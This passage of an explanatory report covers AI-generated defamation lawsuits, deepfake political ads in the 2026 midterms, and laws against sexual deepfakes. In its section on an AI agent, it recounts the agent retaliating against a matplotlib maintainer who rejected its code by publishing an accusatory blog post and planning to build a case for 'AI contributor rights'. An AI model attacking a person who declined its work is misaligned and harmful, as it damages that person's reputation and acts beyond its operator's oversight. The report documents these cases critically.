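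Darien later received a much longer sentence for a different crime. He pleaded guilty in federal court to sexually exploiting a child (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*) and will spend about two decades in prison (WCBM, 2026, *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes*).

If Darien had only told people that Eiswert, the principal, was a racist, they could have asked how he knew, and some would have discounted the story because the two had quarrelled. With the recording, listeners thought they were hearing Eiswert himself rather than someone else's accusation, and they would have expected a guilty man to deny it too. Every copy of a recording is also as convincing as the original, whereas a rumour changes as people repeat it.

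Forging a recording can leave traces, such as searches and emails, that a whispered rumour doesn't. Fault is also easy to prove, because whoever forges a recording knows it is false. That knowledge would satisfy even the actual-malice standard, so it would hardly matter whether a court treated a school principal as a private person or a public official. People who shared the clip because they believed it are harder to hold liable, since they may have been careless at most and federal immunity for online content may protect them anyway.

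### How a model comes to accuse someone

A language model writes likely text, which can be false. It has learned what lawsuits and news stories look like from many examples, but most people barely appear in its training text. If a user asks about a document the model can't open, it may write a typical one instead, with a plaintiff, defendant and accusation that fit the subject.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, draw on web pages as well as the model's training. The web pages should prevent some inventions, but the model can still attach a fact about one person or company to another. Minnesota's attorney general had sued several solar companies, and an AI Overview allegedly named a competitor, Wolf River Electric, as a defendant too, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025).

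Something similar probably happened to James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint, which alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Keene is known for befriending a suspected serial killer in prison to get a confession, and that man is the one serving a life sentence.

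The links beside such a summary can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Keene alleges that Google cited a Wikipedia article for its claim that he had a life sentence, though the article didn't mention one. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may not expose the error either, because once an accusation is in the conversation, the model is likely to add details that fit it, which may include dates, victims and sources.

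### Why OpenAI won

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, probably brought the first of these suits to reach a judgment in the United States. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, and it falsely described the complaint as accusing him of fraud and embezzlement. According to *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, ChatGPT made up a case in which Alan Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation.

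A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, mentions two reasons: ChatGPT warned users that it sometimes produced inaccurate information, and the journalist admitted that he hadn't believed the accusation.

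*OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* reports that Walters also failed to prove either negligence or actual malice. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but the court said he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

The finding about the reader will apply to few cases, because few false accusations will be read only by one sceptical journalist. The reasoning about fault could apply to many more. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so if fault requires knowledge about a particular sentence, the company will almost never be at fault the first time a false statement appears.

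That seems right for actual malice, which concerns what someone knew or suspected, but it is less convincing for negligence. A carmaker that skimps on brakes can be negligent without knowing who will crash, and an AI company can likewise predict that its product will generate false accusations against some people. It is difficult to say what reasonable care would have required, since no developer has found a way to prevent such errors entirely.

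### The cases against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its AI. They settled in August, leaving the legal questions open, and Starbuck then advised Meta on AI bias.

In October 2025, he sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools had allegedly produced between August and October. They included false claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements were true. On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it can now move to discovery, when the two sides obtain evidence from each other.

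The victory is limited because, at this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later because the court had no evidence of their wording or who had seen them. Unlike the Georgia court, she didn't require proof that readers had believed the statements, because Delaware law doesn't.

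Google objected that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who had received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about such claims, and that Google's AI had "admitted" to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. He also relied on an AI output that attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google replied that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up.

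Google's argument is more convincing, even though the judge couldn't accept it at this stage. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and an exact figure is the kind of detail a model invents. Google's logs would be far better evidence than the chatbot's figure. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the judge called the theory of deliberate bias sensational.

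Starbuck's stronger evidence on fault is two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If they described the same false claims, and the responsible people read them and did nothing, he could argue that Google knew. The court hasn't seen the letters, so it doesn't yet know what they said.

Wolf River's case may be easier to win. The company noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024, and customers said they had read on Google about a settlement with the attorney general over deceptive sales. Its executives tried Google's correction tools without success, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), and sued in March 2025. One customer allegedly ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive assured them the story was false.

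The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, considers Wolf River's case against Google considerably stronger than some earlier ones. Wolf River has evidence of lost business and is apparently not a public figure, so it should only need to prove negligence. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has tested these figures. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late. No court seems to have ruled on the substance since.

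A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements had continued into late September, long after he told Google about them.

PPC Land, reporting on Wolf River's suit, counted at least six American suits over AI defamation in two years. The plaintiffs here are a radio host, an activist, an author whose life inspired a television series, and a business. An ordinary person may never learn what a chatbot tells others about them, and a landlord or employer who turns them down because of it is unlikely to tell them why.

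### Is the summary Google's own statement?

A Munich court addressed this in 2026. Two publishing companies sued because Google's AI Overviews described them as known for dubious business practices, when the source material concerned a different company. According to UTS (2026), Google argued that it hadn't adopted the third-party content as its own and relied on the protection European law gives search engines that merely list other people's pages.

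The court rejected this. According to PPC Land, the summary was an independent answer rather than a list of results because it combined material from several sources under headings that appeared in none of them. A similar summary had appeared even after the companies sent Google a formal legal warning. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google will appeal.

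The court's distinction makes sense because someone looking at a list of links can see who made an accusation and judge the source, while a summary merges the sources into one answer under Google's name. In this case no other website had made the accusation, so Google was the only possible publisher. However, the ruling may also make Google reluctant to summarise accurate reports of wrongdoing.

### An agent that published an attack

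An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or posting online. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

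The post was about 1,100 words long. A follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described Shambaugh as protecting his ego and listed next steps, such as monitoring his response and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the agent's contribution because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his account. The technology site Ars Technica then published made-up quotations attributed to him, which an AI tool had generated. His blog blocks such tools, and he suspects that the tool couldn't open the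 page and produced plausible quotations instead.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder reports that the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before it went up. The full statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, is less clear because it includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to "be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, so it isn't clear who wrote which lines.

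Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is a log showing activity day and night for 59 hours. The attack was published eight hours in. The log makes it very likely that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have given it a short instruction at the right moment.

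The post may not have been defamatory in law. Shambaugh calls it defamatory and says it contained obvious factual errors, but accusations of prejudice and insecurity are mostly opinion. If any of the errors damaged his reputation, he would probably have to prove only negligence, because maintaining a software library is unlikely to make him a public figure.

The agent can't be sued because it is not a legal person. The operator is the obvious defendant because they gave unsupervised software a public blog and told it to handle disputes by itself. The operator could reply that the attack was hard to foresee because nobody had reported one like it before. That argument is weaker for anyone who does the same now. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote angry blog posts about the volunteer editors who had banned it. Rathbun's operator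 also kept the agent running for six days after the attack. If someone knowingly leaves a defamatory post on their own blog, a court might hold them responsible for it from then on.

A claim against the companies that supplied the models would be harder. The operator switched between several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh would first have to find out whose model wrote the post. Google decides where AI Overviews appear and what they are for, but the operator made those choices for this agent.

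Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure in July 2026 that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously by AI, Claims Journal reports. A victim could then sue such a firm, but would recover little if the firm had no money and its human backers weren't liable. Shambaugh, who never learned the name of the operator in his case, wants rules that make operators liable and let others trace an agent's owner.

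### Where fault is hard to establish

| | A user fabricates | A chatbot invents | An agent publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Yes, if the fake passes as real | Often, but disclaimers may matter | Uncertain if the post is mostly opinion |
| Communication to others | Easy to show once the fake spreads | Mostly recorded in the company's logs | Easy to show, since the post is public |
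| Fault | Clear, because the forger knows the truth | Hard to prove before a complaint, easier after | Depends on the operator's instructions and supervision |
| Damage | Threats, suspension, loss of a job | Hard to trace unless someone explains why they left | Hard to measure |
| Likeliest defendant | The forger | The company that runs the chatbot | The operator |

Someone defamed by a forgery mainly has to identify the forger, as Eiswert did within days, although the police took months to gather the evidence. Someone defamed by a chatbot knows whom to sue but has to show that the company was at fault, even though its staff never saw the statement. Someone defamed by an AI agent can face both problems, because the agent's operator may be anonymous and may not have read the post either.

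The most useful thing a chatbot's victim can do is tell the company about the false statement, because its staff can then no longer say they didn't know. The message should quote the exact words and give the date and the question that produced them. It would also be best to ask for written confirmation, since Starbuck's case may depend on what he wrote in his letters and who at Google read them.

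Even then, it isn't settled what the company has to do. A newspaper can retract an article, but a model doesn't store the accusation as a sentence that someone can delete, and it may produce a different version the next day. The company can filter answers that mention the person's name, but this may also block true information and affect other people with the same name. If courts require a filter after a specific complaint, they will protect people who discover the accusation, but people who never see it will still depend on how careful the company was beforehand.

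## What do deepfakes do to political candidates?

In the 2026 American midterm elections, candidates and political groups paid to show deepfakes of their opponents on television and online under their own names, whereas the fake recording of the Pikesville principal had circulated anonymously. In experiments, such fakes can lower people's opinion of the person shown, but apparently no more than the same false claim does in writing. No study has shown that a deepfake decided an election.

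### What the midterm figures count

By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that sponsors spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Over 70% had no notice that they contained AI. The ads ran in 34 states, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

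The Wesleyan Media Project had published two earlier counts, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) in September.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Ads with an AI notice | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 48% | 70% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
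| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The share of ads with an AI notice fell as the list grew, but this may partly reflect how the researchers search. They follow news reports, look for ads with a notice, and have staff watch for signs of AI. Ads with a notice are the easiest to find, so the true share in October was probably below 27%. The researchers also expect their totals to be too low, because nobody can spot every use of AI.

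Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a later figure from Poynter, a journalism institute, and says 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 90% looks more like a share of spending, because in October Republicans accounted for 88% of spending but only 81% of the ads. If the later figure comes from an updated version of the same list, raising the Republican share of ads to 90% would have required about 200 new ads in three weeks, all of them Republican.

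The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, which is usually far more than the ads cost to make. They include the full amount spent showing each ad, whether AI generated a single handshake or the entire ad. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, based on AI use in the 2024 elections, argues that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not cheaper to distribute. The midterm spending fits that argument, because a campaign with millions of dollars for airtime could have run conventional attack ads instead.

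Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because their voters view it more favourably. Some Democrats also deliberately avoid AI. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes a Democratic training course, taken by more than 1,000 people, that advises against making fake videos of opponents. But candidates of both parties used AI in the Texas primaries, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

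### Stand-ins, invented scenes and invented speech

Some of the 220 ads used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. These ads mislead nobody about a candidate. The same is true of an ad from Kathy Hochul's Republican opponent for governor, in which the Tooth Fairy complains that she can't afford to work in Hochul's New York.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad by a group aligned with Senate Republicans that showed a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments, to mock his reported campaign spending on hair and makeup. In another ad, by a Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, a fake Josh Shapiro thanked data centres for the ad itself.

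An invented scene can be as bad as invented speech. In Michigan, an ad from a group called Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Viewers can understand the accusation without hearing him speak. The ad included a written and a spoken AI notice, and the group told CNN that it was based on El-Sayed's public statements and on records about him and his associates.

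The Wesleyan total doesn't separate these uses, so it can't show how many of the 220 ads were deepfakes of a candidate.

### Three attacks and the replies of their makers

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released an ad in September in which a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon. The fake Talarico says that God was nonbinary and created six genders, and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity".

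Talarico, a Presbyterian seminarian, had said something close to each of these lines. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* traces them to their sources. Talarico had called God nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. The line about six genders comes from a 2021 debate in which he discussed variations in human chromosomes. He had described himself as a Christian who hates Christianity, but then explained why he kept returning to the faith. Paxton's campaign took these remarks out of context, changed some of the wording, and joined them into a speech Talarico never gave.

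The campaign didn't answer The Advocate's questions about why it hadn't used real footage. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), a conservative commentary, defends the ad by presenting it as Talarico's own words, though it also calls the monologue fictional. Senate Republicans had used a similar defence for their own deepfake of Talarico in March. KEYT reports that a source familiar with their thinking said they had only put his real words into visual form. The source had no comment on the lines they seemed to have made up.

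The defence is partly right, because Talarico did call God nonbinary. But viewers can't tell which lines are quotations, which are altered and which are new.

**Derrick Van Orden on Rebecca Cooke.** In August, Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a deepfake video of Cooke, his Democratic opponent. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reports that the fake Cooke wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give illegal immigrants free healthcare. *Dem Candidate Sends "Cease and Desist" Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads* (Chris Walker, 2026) attributes the corruption line to a fake Joe Biden talking to her.

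On September 30, Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop. He replied publicly with another AI video that showed a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

Most viewers would recognise the line about corruption as an attack, because nobody campaigns on being corrupt. But some may still believe the line about free healthcare for illegal immigrants, because some politicians do support that. Cooke's campaign says the videos attribute views to her that she rejects.

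Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, released an ad over the Labor Day weekend that shows a fake version of his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a University of Texas football game. According to the San Antonio Current, the fake Goodwin proposes taxes on soda, brisket and happiness and wants the crowd to chant "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint. Patrick's campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".

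### An Irish candidate appears to withdraw

The American ads attacked candidates' opinions and character. A fake can also misinform people about the election itself. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin by the national broadcaster RTÉ. In it, the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to announce her withdrawal.

Connolly called the video a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters, and Meta removed it. She still won, with about 63% of the vote. The video may have kept some of her supporters at home, but there is no way to tell from the result how many.

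A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn only works on people who believe it, whereas Patrick's brisket tax can make a point about Goodwin even when everyone knows she never proposed one. The fake withdrawal is also easier to refute, because the candidate only has to say she is still running. It is most dangerous just before the polls open, when she may not have time to reach everyone who saw it.

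The German Marshall Fund, an American foreign-policy institute, tracked 133 election deepfakes in 30 countries for its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*. It found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as significant. Sound was the most common element, present in 69% of cases, while 55% included video.

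### Sexual deepfakes of women in politics

Deepfakes of women in politics are often sexual, and the people who make them may have no interest in the next election. In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, reported that it had searched well-known sexual deepfake sites for members of Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of such material, involving 26 members, 25 of them women. About one in six women in Congress at the time were affected, compared with far less than 1% of the men.

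The 35,000 mentions are a poor guide to how many fakes existed, because one video can appear under several links. The count of members is more reliable, though it is probably a minimum because the search covered public websites and not private chat groups. Most of the material came down soon after the researchers alerted the members' offices, a faster response than other victims, such as schoolgirls or former partners, can usually expect.

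In April 2022, a few weeks before an election, people began sharing a pornographic video on WhatsApp that seemed to show Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature. Hunter says it was a deepfake, though nobody has publicly established how it was made. She says strangers sent her sexual messages and a man approached her in the street. She kept her seat by 14 votes, so the video could have lost her the seat by changing very few minds.

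The evidence that this kind of abuse drives women out of public life is less direct. Davies's *'Virtual rape'* describes a late-2025 UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries. Of these women, 41% had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out in their work. But only 6%, or about 40 women, had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images. The 41% were avoiding online abuse of every kind, most of which doesn't require AI.

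The women were mainly journalists, activists and human rights defenders, so the study doesn't measure what candidates do. It also leaves out women who had already left public roles, since it surveyed only those who still had them. Neither study includes women who decide not to stand for election because of what happened to someone like Hunter.

### Do the fakes change opinions?

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) compared a deepfake with the same false story in other forms, in two experiments with 5,750 Americans. In the first, participants read a simulated news feed. Some feeds included a made-up scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented at random as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording or a written headline. A comparison group saw no scandal.

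Up to half of the participants found the deepfake videos credible. That is a high rate for events that never happened, but fake text and audio were just as credible, and text costs nothing to write. The videos also didn't make people feel noticeably worse about Warren than the other formats did. They were made with tools from around 2020, so a 2026 video might do better, though it would still need to outperform text to give a manipulator any advantage.

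In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues showed more than 7,600 Americans either real political videos or written versions of them. People who saw the videos were clearly more likely to believe that the speaker had said the words, but their opinions changed only slightly more than those of people who read the text. A campaign may therefore gain less than it expects from making a fake more believable.

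In a small Dutch experiment, a deepfake made viewers think less of the politician it showed, but no less of his party. Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 participants a fake video in which Sybrand Buma, then a well-known Christian Democrat, jokes about the crucifixion, and showed others the original clip. The experiment had no written version of the joke, so it can't separate the effect of the video format from the effect of the joke.

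Many states rely on labels, on the assumption that viewers will disregard a video they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments, 175, 275 and 223 participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning, which in some versions said that the specific video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

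Participants in those experiments knew nothing else about the person they watched. Most Texans already had an opinion of Paxton's party, if not of Talarico himself, so a fake monologue was not the only influence on their views. A little-known challenger is more like the people shown in the experiments, so the finding should worry Cooke more than it would a president.

Labels may still deter sponsors from using AI in political ads. In a 2024 experiment at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, an AI label made viewers think worse of the candidate who ran the ad. This would give campaigns a good reason to leave the label off wherever the law allows.

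Democrats in 2026 were betting on such a backlash. Talarico ran one ad in which he walks among televisions playing the attacks on him, and another with the line "Made by humans, not AI." In a poll of 1,568 likely voters for a foundation linked to political consultants, 95% said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But an ad can influence people who disapprove of it. Voters have long told pollsters that they dislike negative advertising, and campaigns keep buying it.

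### Do they change votes?

None of these experiments measured how participants actually voted. The best guide to the effect on votes is research on ordinary political ads, which suggests small effects. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck combined 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the share intending to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points.

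Suppose a deepfake works as well as an average ad, half of the voters see it, and everyone it persuades switches from one candidate to the other. The margin between the two would then change by

2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 percentage points

The calculation probably overstates the effect, because participants stated their intentions right after viewing and such effects usually fade within days. In the Texas Senate race, polls from around the time of Paxton's ad ranged from a five-point lead for Talarico to a one-point lead for Paxton. An effect of 0.7 points would matter only if the race were very close, and it would be too small for a poll to detect.

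Comparing results before and after a deepfake doesn't help much to measure its effect either, because dozens of other ads run at the same time, news breaks in the same week, and the opponent replies. A campaign could measure the effect by showing a deepfake in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional attack in others, then comparing the votes. No campaign has published results from such a test.

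### How a real recording becomes deniable

Once voters know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught on a real one can say it is a deepfake, without needing any software. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Politicians do try to dismiss real images and videos as AI fakes. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport near Detroit, although thousands of people and several news agencies' photographers had been there. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, even though his staff had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

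In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely dismissing reports of real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then read a denial from the politician. Denials of written reports won back some support, including among people from the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. They mostly failed when participants had seen a video.

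Nobody knows whether this reassuring result would hold in 2026. The researchers began these experiments in 2020, when few people had seen a good deepfake. The denial failed because people trusted video, and every realistic fake gives them a reason to trust it less.

In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, participants sorted real clips of politicians from fake ones. Participants' party affiliation made little difference to how well they spotted the fakes, but it made a large difference with the real clips, which they tended to call fake when the clips embarrassed their own side. Supporters may therefore dismiss an authentic recording before the politician denies it.

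Ads that mix real and invented quotations add to the problem. When a campaign puts an opponent's real but awkward remark into a fake monologue, it gives the opponent a fair reason to reject all of it, including the part they said. Paxton would have had a stronger case against Talarico if he had used the original footage.

Nate Persily of Stanford Law School argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that AI is speeding up an existing loss of faith in institutions. Experimental support for this is modest. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama and found that it left more people uncertain than deceived. Those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Some of that distrust is healthy, but voters who also stop believing accurate reports have less information to base their vote on.

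### What the law requires

No federal law deals specifically with AI in political ads. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules and pointed instead to an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign. That ban doesn't obviously cover an attack ad that names its real sponsor.

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that both Solender and Josephine Walker use. Solender says four states prohibit certain uses and another 27 require disclosure. Walker counts at least 28 that require disclosure, so at least one state presumably has both kinds of rule.

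None of the three candidates above got much help from these laws:

- Talarico was running for a federal office, and the Texas law covers only state races, Common Dreams reports. Attempts to strengthen it failed in the state's Republican-controlled legislature.
- Cooke was too. Her lawyers accused Van Orden of violating the spirit of Wisconsin's law, because the law itself doesn't apply to federal candidates.
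- Goodwin was running for a state office, but the Texas law applies only in the 30 days before an election. Patrick's ad came out about eight weeks before the vote. Goodwin argues that the 30 days should run back from the start of early voting, which would still cover only showings from the second half of September onwards.

Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), reports that state officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, broke a two-year-old disclosure law with videos he posted on social media. The case will test whether the state can enforce the law, but any penalty will come after the voting.

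Even a fake clearly meant to deceive voters can be hard to punish. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning a call that faked President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

A candidate can also sue for defamation. But in a 1991 case about altered quotations in a magazine, the Supreme Court ruled that changing someone's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. Paxton's lawyers could use that ruling to defend the line about a nonbinary God, though it would help less with lines that aren't based on real quotations.

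### Parody and free speech

Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos online, has brought the best-known challenges to these laws. In July 2024, he published an imitation of a Harris campaign ad in which a cloned voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk then shared it with millions of people without the label.

California passed two laws that September. One banned materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and exempted parody only if it carried a prominent notice. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued over both laws, and Musk's company X Corp. challenged the second. Kohls argued that a notice of the required size would have filled his whole screen.

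A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and ruled against both in August 2025. He found that the ban on deceptive content violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In his view, false political speech should usually be answered with more speech rather than banned. He also found that the duty on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

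In Minnesota, by contrast, the courts left the state's deepfake law in force. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election in order to influence the result. Kohls and a Republican legislator asked a court to suspend it, but the judge refused in January 2025, and an appeals court upheld the refusal later that year. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. They refused because Kohls had labelled his videos as parody and so faced no real threat of prosecution, and because the legislator had waited too long to sue. X Corp. also challenged the law in April 2025, and its suit raised the constitutional question more directly because the company hosts videos that carry no label.

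The case for protecting parody is strong. Cartoonists and impersonators have long attributed invented words to politicians, and a label can ruin a joke that depends on seeming serious. A ban on deceptive content also requires an official to decide what is deceptive, and that official may belong to the party that the content attacks. A version of the El-Sayed or Talarico ads made with actors in wigs would have been legal in nearly every state.

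Critics reply that the makers of such ads often call them parody only after someone complains. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people scroll too quickly to notice the clues, and that the makers are often happy if viewers take the ads literally. Viewers can also see that an actor in a wig is not the candidate, but they may not be able to tell with a deepfake.

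One way to separate the cases is by whether the ad works only if viewers know it is fake. Patrick's does, because a tax on happiness is funny only as an exaggeration. Paxton's works at least as well on viewers who think Talarico gave the speech. A law that covered only realistic fakes of speech and exempted caricature would restrict less than California's did. But someone would still have to tell the two apart during a campaign, which would be hard with Van Orden's video because it combines a joke and a plausible false position in the same sentence.

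## What have laws against sexual deepfakes achieved?

Since 2025, laws against sexual deepfakes have led to a few American prosecutions and the seizure of a large website. They now also require platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. There is no good evidence yet that the laws have reduced the number of images or victims. The removal requirement has been in force for only half a year, and the best study of posting before and after Congress acted covers a period before the requirement took effect.

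### What the Take It Down Act does

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. The act created a crime and a takedown duty, which requires platforms to remove specified content within a set time after a report. The crime took effect immediately and the duty a year later, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The crime is to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or generated. Two further conditions apply to generated images of adults, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). The image must not show a matter of public concern, and the person posting it must have intended or caused harm. Someone who makes a deepfake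 of an adult but never shares or threatens to share it doesn't commit this crime.

The takedown duty applies to websites and apps that mainly carry their users' posts. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear what "reasonable efforts" means. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. Platforms may face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

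### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, the Ohio stalker, was the first person convicted under the Act. The new crime carries at most two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors, so most of his 15-year sentence must come from his other convictions. The Act was in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign, and federal prosecutors could charge cyberstalking without it.

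The first response in the Strahler case achieved little. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend to one of the women while secretly sending her the images. The police questioned him two days after she contacted them, and he reportedly confessed. He received a minor local charge and an order to stay away from her, but three months later one of her co-workers began receiving the pictures. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026).

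The cases against two men arrested in May 2026 will be a better test, because the complaints charge only the new crime. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that a New Jersey man posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that a 20-year-old Texan posted about 113 albums showing about 50. The Texan's alleged victims include private people, and one album reportedly started from graduation pictures in a high-school yearbook. Neither man has been convicted.

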